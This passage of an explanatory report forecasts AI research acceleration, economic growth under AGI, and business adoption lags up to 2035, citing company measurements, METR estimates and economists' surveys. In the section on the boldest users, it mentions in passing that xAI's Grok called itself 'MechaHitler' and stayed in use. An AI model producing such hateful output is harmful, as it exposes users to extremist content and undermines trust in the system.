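The same arithmetic applies to some definitions of AGI. Under LEAP's definition, AGI needs to outperform professionals on only 90% of the tasks in an occupation. If the other 10% took a tenth of researchers' time and nobody could skip them, AGI would speed up research at most tenfold. A system that met the HLMI definition would not have this limit.

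*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, running more copies of an AI that can't choose good research questions brings smaller and smaller gains. The model leaves out the possibility that experiments run short of computing power, so it may make an intelligence explosion look easier than it is.

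Chan and colleagues also discuss how time and data could limit progress. A training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't shorten it directly, though companies can keep improving a model after its main training. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback.

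### How much research AI does now

AI companies have published many measurements of how much research AI does. Most describe activity inside the company, which is easier to count than progress.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale from no use to full autonomy. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, and that more than 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. But Anthropic did not rate Claude as fully autonomous in any research area it measured.

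OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. By its own measurements, OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

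The intern needed a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so AI completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also says its overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its activity figures.

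Self-reported figures can be wrong even when people answer honestly. METR (2026) distinguishes between how much faster people work with AI and how much more valuable their work becomes. Researchers may use AI to quickly do extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If an engineer produces ten charts in the time one used to take, but only two are useful, speed has risen tenfold and value at most twofold. Speed can also understate the gain in value, for example when AI makes it possible to do a valuable project that nobody could have attempted before.

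METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

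Tests of AI's research ability give mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which an automated system took a research project from idea through experiments to finished paper, and the paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. AI is also sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

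### How much faster research has become

Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its research pace by September 2026. In an assessment published in November, METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times. The Argentine news article *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in Diario Popular, reports a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times after METR allowed for other sources of error. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have sped up research about 1.7 times.

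The two findings may differ mainly because METR had later data and used its own method. METR also said its estimate might be too high, because the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI had sped up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

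AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which reasoning models had already raised. These models are therefore unlikely to explain all of the later speed-up.

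| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude writes | Over 90% (November 2026) | Anthropic |
| Days of AI work per day of human research work | 5.7 (November 2026) | OpenAI |
| Four-to-eight-hour successes that needed human help | Over half (mid-2026) | OpenAI |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic compared with its earlier pace | About 1.9 times (October 2026) | METR, using Anthropic's data |

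AI's share of the work has grown far more than the pace of progress has. The models predict this if experiments, planning or training time limit research. If Claude writes nearly all the code, writing code faster will help less and less.

#### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Even if AI doubled the pace of research, that alone would not be an intelligence explosion. If AI's help then stopped growing, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips.

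One analysis estimates how much more productive AI research becomes when AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and this loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, the analysis puts the actual gain at about 9% a point since companies introduced coding agents. Over a 15-point rise, 9% a point makes research 3.6 times as productive, whereas 15% would make it about eight times as productive.

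Cunningham and colleagues call the result a rough calculation, and the 9% relies on the kind of self-report METR distrusts. If engineers exaggerate, the loop is even further from sustaining itself. But the gain per point appears to be rising, so the calculation does not rule out an explosion soon. Chan and colleagues likewise think the threshold lies ahead and newer systems are approaching it.

Anthropic also seems to think that a larger speed-up may be close. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company said in a November stock-market filing that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors would welcome such a claim, but it could also bring stricter safety requirements and more attention from regulators, so the company has reasons not to make it lightly.

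### Forecasts of a threefold pace

Two widely used forecasts probably come from METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Forecasters estimated the probability that six years of AI progress at the usual pace would happen in only two years. The median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among superforecasters.

To make six years of progress in two, the whole field would have to average three times its usual pace for two years. That pace is the top of METR's range for Anthropic in October 2026. But the forecasts are probably too low now. The pilot study said AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, while Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that put this in mid-2028. LEAP's panelists and the earlier superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on most tests.

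The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, gives a powerful feedback loop much more weight than the pilot study's participants did. But nobody has observed research continue to accelerate after full automation, and the estimates of σ differ on whether it could. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to put the chance that progress reaches a threefold pace for two years before 2035 between 20% and 50%.

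### Effects on generative work by 2035

Faster research would matter most if it brought AGI forward. In the first section's illustration with a three-year adoption lag, moving AGI from 2032 to 2030 adds 20 percentage points to automation by 2035. But any speedup before AGI arrives would come from AI short of AGI. The faster research would also produce other things, such as better coding tools, which belong to the no-AGI baseline and would leave AGI less work to automate.

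Once AGI exists, faster AI research would add less to automation, because AGI can by definition already do nearly all desk work. Further research would mainly make it cheaper and more reliable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms will cut the cost of running a given AI task at least fourfold a year, even without an intelligence explosion. LEAP's definition allows an AI system to cost four times as much as the person it outperforms. At the estimated rate, such a system would match the person's cost within a year.

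An explosion in AI research could therefore save at most about a year in this example. If that cut the adoption lag from three years to two, AGI's expected contribution under the illustration's early view would rise from 9 percentage points to 12.6. This gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than one might expect from an explosion.

For work that AI can already do, the saving would be smaller still. If the computing cost of a given task fell fourfold each year, a task that costs $1,000 in late 2026 would cost less than a cent by late 2035. Lowering the cost faster would hardly affect whether a business used AI for that task in 2035. Genewein and colleagues caution that costs may fall more slowly if useful work keeps requiring larger models.

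The effects would also vary by type of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI software run more efficiently, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results, so a feedback loop would probably improve coding first. It would probably do less for advertising or animation, where results are harder to check. Research might solve this, for instance by producing AI that needs much less feedback to learn, but the feedback model does not imply that it would.

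Automating customer service depends even less on the pace of research where the obstacle is managers' distrust rather than AI's ability. Managers may eventually trust a better model because it makes fewer mistakes, but businesses would still need time to collect evidence that it does.

An explosion could even slow automation for a while, because chips running experiments can't serve customers at the same time. Genewein and colleagues note that AI research might take up a large share of any new computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models within a week. A company that believed an explosion was close would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and perhaps its best model, for its own research. Its customers would then pay more for AI or wait longer for it.

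## Whether AGI would speed up economic growth

If AGI could replace workers throughout the economy, not just in AI research, output would rise. Companies could spend some of the extra output on more AI, which would raise output again. Some researchers think this loop could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, ten times its recent pace. Most economists expect growth of only a few per cent a year, even if AI progresses rapidly.

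### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil expects AI to finish automating remote work only around 2045, but he co-wrote one of the fullest arguments for very fast growth afterwards. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as "explosive" if world output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak.

They argue that a company can buy more machines with its profits, but investment can't quickly produce more people. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up over the centuries. That loop broke around 1900, because richer families began to have fewer children. In their view, AI that could replace workers would restore the loop.

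As a made-up example, suppose an AI worker costs $20,000 to build and adds $50,000 a year to output, and its owners spend a fifth of that added output on building more. Owners who started with 100 AI workers would build 50 more in the first year and, with 150 workers, another 75 in the second.

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on two numbers. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when everything that investment can buy increases by 1%. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort increases by 1%. Growth keeps accelerating if

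d + r > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of 0.32 from research on American productivity. They assume that labour accounts for about 70% of production, so d is about 0.3 today and r + d is well below 1. If AI could do all the work, doubling every input should roughly double output, so d would be close to 1. The condition would hold for any d above 0.68, so it could still be met if land or energy limited output somewhat.

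Explosive growth could happen even without better technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI worker needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, Cotra's estimate for the human brain, and costs $15,000. The economy would then grow by 30% a year if it invested about 20% of its output.

That cost looks too low. On their own assumptions, a chip that costs $60,000, including three years of electricity, does the work of 1.6 brains, so an AI worker would cost $37,500 and the economy would have to invest about 38% of its output. But they estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which would have brought the cost down to about $16,000 by late 2026. The required investment would then be about 21% of output, or roughly twice that including the replacement of worn-out chips and equipment. None of these figures includes robot bodies, and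 a typical industrial robot costs about $100,000.

#### Nine objections

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains are too large for lasting worldwide restrictions | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold | Unlikely |
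| AI will automate tasks slowly | The last tasks add the most output, so growth would surge at the end | Unlikely |
| AI will be too hard to control | People would keep some tasks, but probably too few | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Agencies have measured past growth without a consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | Building more AI workers could be enough | Very unlikely |
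| People will prefer human services | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are still far away | Very unlikely |

Despite these verdicts, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50% if AGI arrives. The two judgments are compatible because even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be high. With five independent objections at 15% each, for example, it would be 56%. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report they build on, had put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

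Most of the replies make a better case for explosive growth by 2100 than by 2035. On regulation, for example, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around the bans, and England had repealed them by the 1840s. But the bans lasted for decades, and even a ten-year restriction on AI would prevent explosive growth by 2035.

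The reply about equipment is also optimistic. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its fastest, and Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling the 15% rate is feasible with AI. But China could import machinery and copy existing technology, while a world economy growing by 30% a year would have to make all its own equipment.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's simulation of the growth loop, which anyone can run online. In the simulation, investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and lets companies run more AI workers. This raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Users can change assumptions such as how much computing power full automation requires and how costly it is to expand production quickly.

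According to Cunningham, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035 with the default settings. He also quotes a result in which growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and another, presumably with less favourable settings, in which growth is 12% when 40% are automated.

These results assume that a benevolent planner runs the whole economy and, in the standard version, foresees the future perfectly. The planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Five of the largest American technology companies together made $448 billion of capital investments that year, less than a fiftieth as much, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The model also leaves out shortages of training data, which could slow growth, and productivity growth unrelated to AI, which would make growth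 a little faster.

Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he does not expect the American economy to grow by an average of 30% a year over the next decade. The simulation is better evidence that enormous investment in AI could pay off than that anyone will invest that much.

### The bottleneck reply

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the main argument against explosive growth. They accepted that AI could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but argued that essential work that is hard to improve would hold it back. In farming, for example, machines made food so cheap that the sector shrank to a small part of rich economies, and further improvements now add little to total output. If AI does the same to office work, growth will depend on the work AI still can't do.

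The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which the last section used for labour and computing power in AI research. Here it measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. With a σ of 0.5,

output = 1 / (average of 1/x across all tasks),

where x is the amount of work that goes into each task. At first x is 1 everywhere, so output is 1. Suppose AI then does half the tasks in unlimited amounts. For those tasks 1/x falls to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and output doubles. Automating 90% of tasks reduces the average to 0.1 and raises output tenfold.

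These figures assume that the people AI replaces do no other work. If they move to the remaining tasks, automating half the tasks doubles the number of people on each of the others. The average falls to 0.25, and output is four times as high.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
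| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Gains look modest until AI has automated nearly everything. In the middle column, automating the first 50% of tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99%. If AI took over another 5% of all tasks every year, output would grow by about 5% in the first year, 11% in the eleventh and 100% in the nineteenth. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of these bottlenecks. For example, he notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

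The largest figures in the table are unrealistic because no one can supply unlimited work. If AI could supply only ten times as much work as people do now, even full automation would raise output only tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computers in the world could run at most 100 million AI workers.

The results are also sensitive to σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between labour and capital in the United States, which may differ from substitution between tasks. If AI automates 90% of tasks and displaced workers move, output rises 66-fold when σ is 0.45 and about 50 million-fold when it is 0.87. The second figure is absurd, and mainly shows how much the formula depends on unlimited work by AI.

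In a case they consider pessimistic, σ is one-third and people keep a quarter of all tasks. Output still rises eightfold. They say this would be explosive growth if it took less than a decade, but it would have to take less than eight years, since an eightfold rise over ten years is only 23% a year. If displaced workers could not move to the remaining tasks, output would only double.

#### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

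Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, looked for the effect of bottlenecks in American economic history. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they find that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth.

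Jones and Tonetti then used the same model to simulate the future. Its main assumptions, according to the slides for another of their talks, are that σ is below 1 and that the tasks people automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that, in the simulation, output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4% is about 0.3 percentage points a year.

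Their fastest scenario, by contrast, extends the rapid improvement of computer chips to the whole economy, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

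The two sides therefore agree that bottlenecks matter and disagree mostly about how long they will last. The historical data are good evidence about economies that automate tasks one by one over decades, but weaker evidence about AGI, which by definition could do nearly all desk work as soon as it arrived.

### If physical work stays manual

AGI as LEAP defines it need not do any physical work. Suppose AGI can do unlimited amounts of the work that now takes up 44% of American working hours, the share McKinsey thinks software could automate, and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two kinds of work is 0.5, output would rise 1.8-fold if displaced office workers stopped working and 3.2-fold if they all moved to physical jobs.

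| Time taken to automate all desk work | Extra growth a year if displaced workers stop working | Extra growth a year if they move to physical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| 20 years | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| 40 years | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Most of these growth rates would be extraordinary for a rich country, but none is explosive. Even if every displaced worker moved to another job, desk work would have to be fully automated in less than four and a half years for growth to reach 30% a year. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle column at first. Explosive growth would almost certainly require cheap, capable robots, which factories would still have to build, though AGI might help design them.

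### A bottleneck in software

A large gain in one task can lead to a smaller gain in final output. In programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

With a σ of 0.5, those two figures are consistent if coding makes up about 36% of the work on a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing the code. Even unlimited coding would then increase the number of releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the largest increase they found and releases can differ greatly in how much new software they contain. But METR found a similar gap at Anthropic between staff's estimates of their own productivity and the company's measured progress.

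These results support the bottleneck argument where AI does only part of a job. An AGI that could also plan, test and review software would remove most of the bottlenecks in programming, though a company might still want people to approve each release.

### Wages and growth after full automation

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, has modelled what happens if computers can do every kind of economically valuable work. His 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, from supplementary work, which can stay scarce without holding growth back. In his model, as computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Growth then depends on how fast computing power grows.

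Wages in his model approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If an employer could rent enough computing power to do an accountant's job for $10,000 a year, for example, an accountant could not earn much more than that. People could still have jobs, but their share of total income would approach zero.

Cunningham reports that in Korinek and Suh's model, if full automation takes 20 years, growth reaches about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85% once automation passes a critical point. Both models apply only when AI can also do physical work. In a world with AGI but few robots, physical labor would stay scarce, and electricians could become very well paid.

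### What economists and other forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked several groups to forecast American economic growth. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

Participants gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

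| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The table shows each group's median forecast for average yearly growth. For 2025–2029, the median economist expected 2.0% with slow AI progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Rapid progress would add 1.3 percentage points a year compared with slow progress. By 2050, the American economy would be about 25% larger with rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast. Even so, growth of 3.5% would be below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

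LEAP's panel gave higher figures in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% in recent decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach at least 10%. The median forecast for developing economies was about 6%, close to their growth in the 2000s.

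Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey disagreed about growth mainly because they expected different growth from the same level of AI progress. This accounted for 16.1% of the total variation in their forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, while disagreement about AI's progress accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The survey is good evidence against Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that forecasters mostly disagree about AI rather than economics, though respondents may have had different levels of AI in mind when they answered about the same scenario.

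#### Were they imagining AGI?

The rapid scenario is close to AGI and in some ways goes beyond it. It includes robots, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are, which is a stricter cost limit than LEAP's. Its wording is looser in that AI has to surpass people only at "most" tasks.

Economists mostly explained their modest forecasts by saying that businesses would adopt AI slowly, as they had electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Past growth is another reason for caution. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, despite many important inventions.

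Some of the economists' other answers are hard to reconcile with AGI. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected unemployment to be only 6% in 2050 and office and analytical jobs to make up 20% of the labour force, about the same as today. By then, AI would have outperformed clerical workers and paralegals for 20 years at no extra cost. The median economist also expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

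Either these economists expect very slow adoption or they did not take the scenario literally. In the desk-work calculation above, automation would have to take nearly 60 years to add only one percentage point a year to growth, even if no displaced worker found another job. (With a σ of one-third, it would have to take about 30 years.) Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's charts of past growth may have kept forecasts close to historical rates. When participants departed from the scenario's wording, they most often assumed that robots would improve more slowly than it described.

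The survey is therefore a good reason to doubt that businesses will adopt AI quickly, but it is weaker evidence about how fast an economy would grow after adopting AGI. Growth of 5% to 10% a year seems plausible if AGI takes over most desk work within a decade or two. Growth of 30% a year would also require robots and a much faster build-up of chips and equipment than any country has achieved.

### Growth and generative work by 2035

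Extra growth would hardly increase the automation of generative work by 2035. Growth could help pay for more chips to run AI, but an extra percentage point a year for five years would make the economy only about 5% larger. Growth of 30% a year would make it 3.7 times as large over the same period and could pay for far more chips. But the economy could grow that fast only after AI had taken over most work, including most of the work people now do with generative AI.

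AGI could also automate all of generative AI's work without speeding up growth much. If AI, without human help, did unlimited amounts of the 5.7% of work tasks it assisted with at the end of 2025, output would rise by about 6%, or 12% if the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Both figures assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Spread over nine years, the gain would add 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. Growth of 3% or 4% a year in 2035 would therefore not be evidence that AGI had failed to automate this work.

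## How long adoption takes, and what that leaves for 2035

The last part of the estimate for 2035 is the adoption lag, or how long businesses take to put AI's abilities to use. Earlier technologies that changed how most businesses worked took decades to adopt. Some people expect AGI to spread much faster because it could help install itself.

### Why use comes later than ability

Suppose an insurance company could buy AGI tomorrow to write its claims letters. At present, a clerk drafts each letter, a supervisor approves it, and the payment system accepts instructions only from an employee. If the company changed nothing else, AGI would write each letter in seconds, but the letter would then wait two days for the supervisor's approval. To gain much, the company would have to redesign the whole process, and its staff would have to learn which cases to hand over to AGI.

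Someone also has to check the letters. If a clerk takes 30 minutes to write a letter and 10 minutes to check one, letting AI write them saves at most two-thirds of the clerk's time. The company could stop checking once it trusted the system. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one letter in 1,000 has a serious mistake, it would first have to check about 3,000 letters and find no serious mistakes.

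If the system wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may sue, and the insurer and the AI company may each blame the other. A regulator may require a person to review every refusal. Better AI would make fewer mistakes, but it would not settle who pays for them or change that requirement.

Computing power could also run short, especially if AGI comes early. Ege Erdil estimated that Nvidia's data-centre chips matched about four million human brains in computing power at the end of 2024. If that capacity doubled every year, it would reach the equivalent of 32 million brains by the end of 2027 and 128 million by the end of 2029. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that customers who were ready to adopt might still have to wait.

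### Factory electrification and the personal computer

Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within two years. But in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) found that it took roughly two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) put electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

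In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the old shafts. The large gains came later, when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the rest.

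Those gains required a new factory, and scrapping an old one that still worked was rarely profitable. Electricity also remained expensive until large regional power companies brought the price down during the First World War. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year over the next ten years.

David and Wright credit scarce labour as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and relative to other prices, hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work just as electricity made it possible.

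Personal computers spread faster than electric motors. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that it took about 20 years for PCs to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. The estimate is rough because no one can say exactly when PCs became invaluable, but PCs are a closer comparison for office work than factory motors are.

David and Wright warn against using cases like these to predict a date. Electricity took 38 years to go from Edison's power stations to half of factory power, but that doesn't mean generative AI will take until 2060, 38 years after the release of ChatGPT. In their view, the history helps to explain why gains come late, but the speed of adoption depends on decisions that businesses and governments have yet to make.

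Their comparison with Britain also gives a reason to expect AGI to spread faster than generative AI has. British factories electrified later than American ones but caught up by the end of the 1930s, partly because they could copy a mature technology without repeating the early mistakes. Similarly, a company that had used generative AI for eight years before AGI arrived would already have organized its records and got its staff used to delegating work to AI. But much of the automation made possible by those eight years would happen even without AGI.

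### The productivity J-curve

When a company adopts a technology that changes how it works, this slow reorganisation may cause its measured productivity to fall before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because a graph of productivity looks like a J.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90 units, or 0.9 per employee. The next year the ten go back to their usual jobs, each employee produces 1.2 units, and output rises to 120. The company's accounts show the ten salaries as a cost in the first year, but they don't show the new way of working as an asset. David and Wright describe economic models with the same pattern, in which growth slows while businesses put resources into learning to use a new technology.

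Because of the J-curve, disappointing productivity figures in a technology's first years are weak evidence that it has failed, but they don't suggest that it will succeed either, since a technology that never pays off looks the same at first. By 2035, automation could have risen a good deal without yet showing up in productivity statistics.

### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most influential case that AI will spread slowly. They published it in April 2025 as an essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and continue it in a newsletter of the same name. They think AI is important and compare it to electricity, but they argue that people and institutions can change only so fast, however quickly AI improves.

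*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers develop an ability, companies build products that use it, people learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model can shorten the first stage and perhaps the second, but most of the delay comes later. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, answered the question of how soon AI will transform society with "Over decades."

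Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between access to a technology and use of it. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but nearly a year after it released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. That figure is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks, because much of the barrier was having to choose the thinking model from a menu. Once GPT-5 began choosing for people, use rose dramatically within weeks.

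Kapoor and Narayanan have better evidence from working hours. Their essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In May 2026, they noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about slow effects on the labour market. Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

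All of this evidence shows that adoption has been slow when a person has to learn to use the AI, divide up the task and correct the result. It is weaker evidence about a system that could do all three itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect their limits to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, because the limits lie outside the technology, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. They also decline to describe 2035 in detail, so it is hard to compare the accuracy of their argument with that of forecasts that do.

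### Could AGI do the adopting itself?

Alexander replies that a company adopting computers had to hire technicians, buy specialised software and train its staff, whereas AGI could do that work itself. A company could sign a contract one day, and the system could start connecting itself to the company's records the next. AGI could also plan the employees' training.

Copying would also speed up adoption. Once one copy of an AI system has learned how a business handles refunds, the business can run as many copies as it can pay for, whereas it has to train each new employee separately. AGI would also use the same email, documents and computers as the people it worked with, so most offices would not need major new facilities or equipment to adopt it.

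AGI could therefore help the insurance company shorten some of its delays. It could map the claims process, propose a new one and write the software for it. It could also check past letters to help build evidence of its reliability, though the company would be unwise to let it judge its own work alone. But it could not accept legal responsibility or give itself permission to make payments.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A hospital has to buy such a system, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. xAI also put its chatbot Grok back into service soon after it called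 itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it questions.

This explains well how adoption starts, but it explains less about the average. If the boldest 10% of businesses automate all of a certain kind of work and the rest automate none of it, AI does 10% of that work. The share rises further only if the other businesses follow or lose their customers. Competition could cause this within a few years in advertising or software, but it puts less pressure on hospitals, because patients rarely switch hospitals over paperwork.

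#### Marketing copy

A shop that wants 200 product descriptions faces few of these barriers. Nobody needs a licence to write them, a manager can read one in under a minute, and the shop can correct a dull or inaccurate one the same afternoon. If a freelancer used to write them, the shop can stop ordering. It can also show two versions to different customers and compare sales, so it doesn't need years to find out whether the AI's version is good enough. Descriptions of medicines or investments are an exception, because a lawyer may have to approve them.

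The reply therefore holds for most marketing copy, where adoption could lag by a year or less. But the same lack of barriers lets shops automate with AI short of AGI, so AGI could have little left to add by 2035, however fast shops adopted it.

#### Medical documentation

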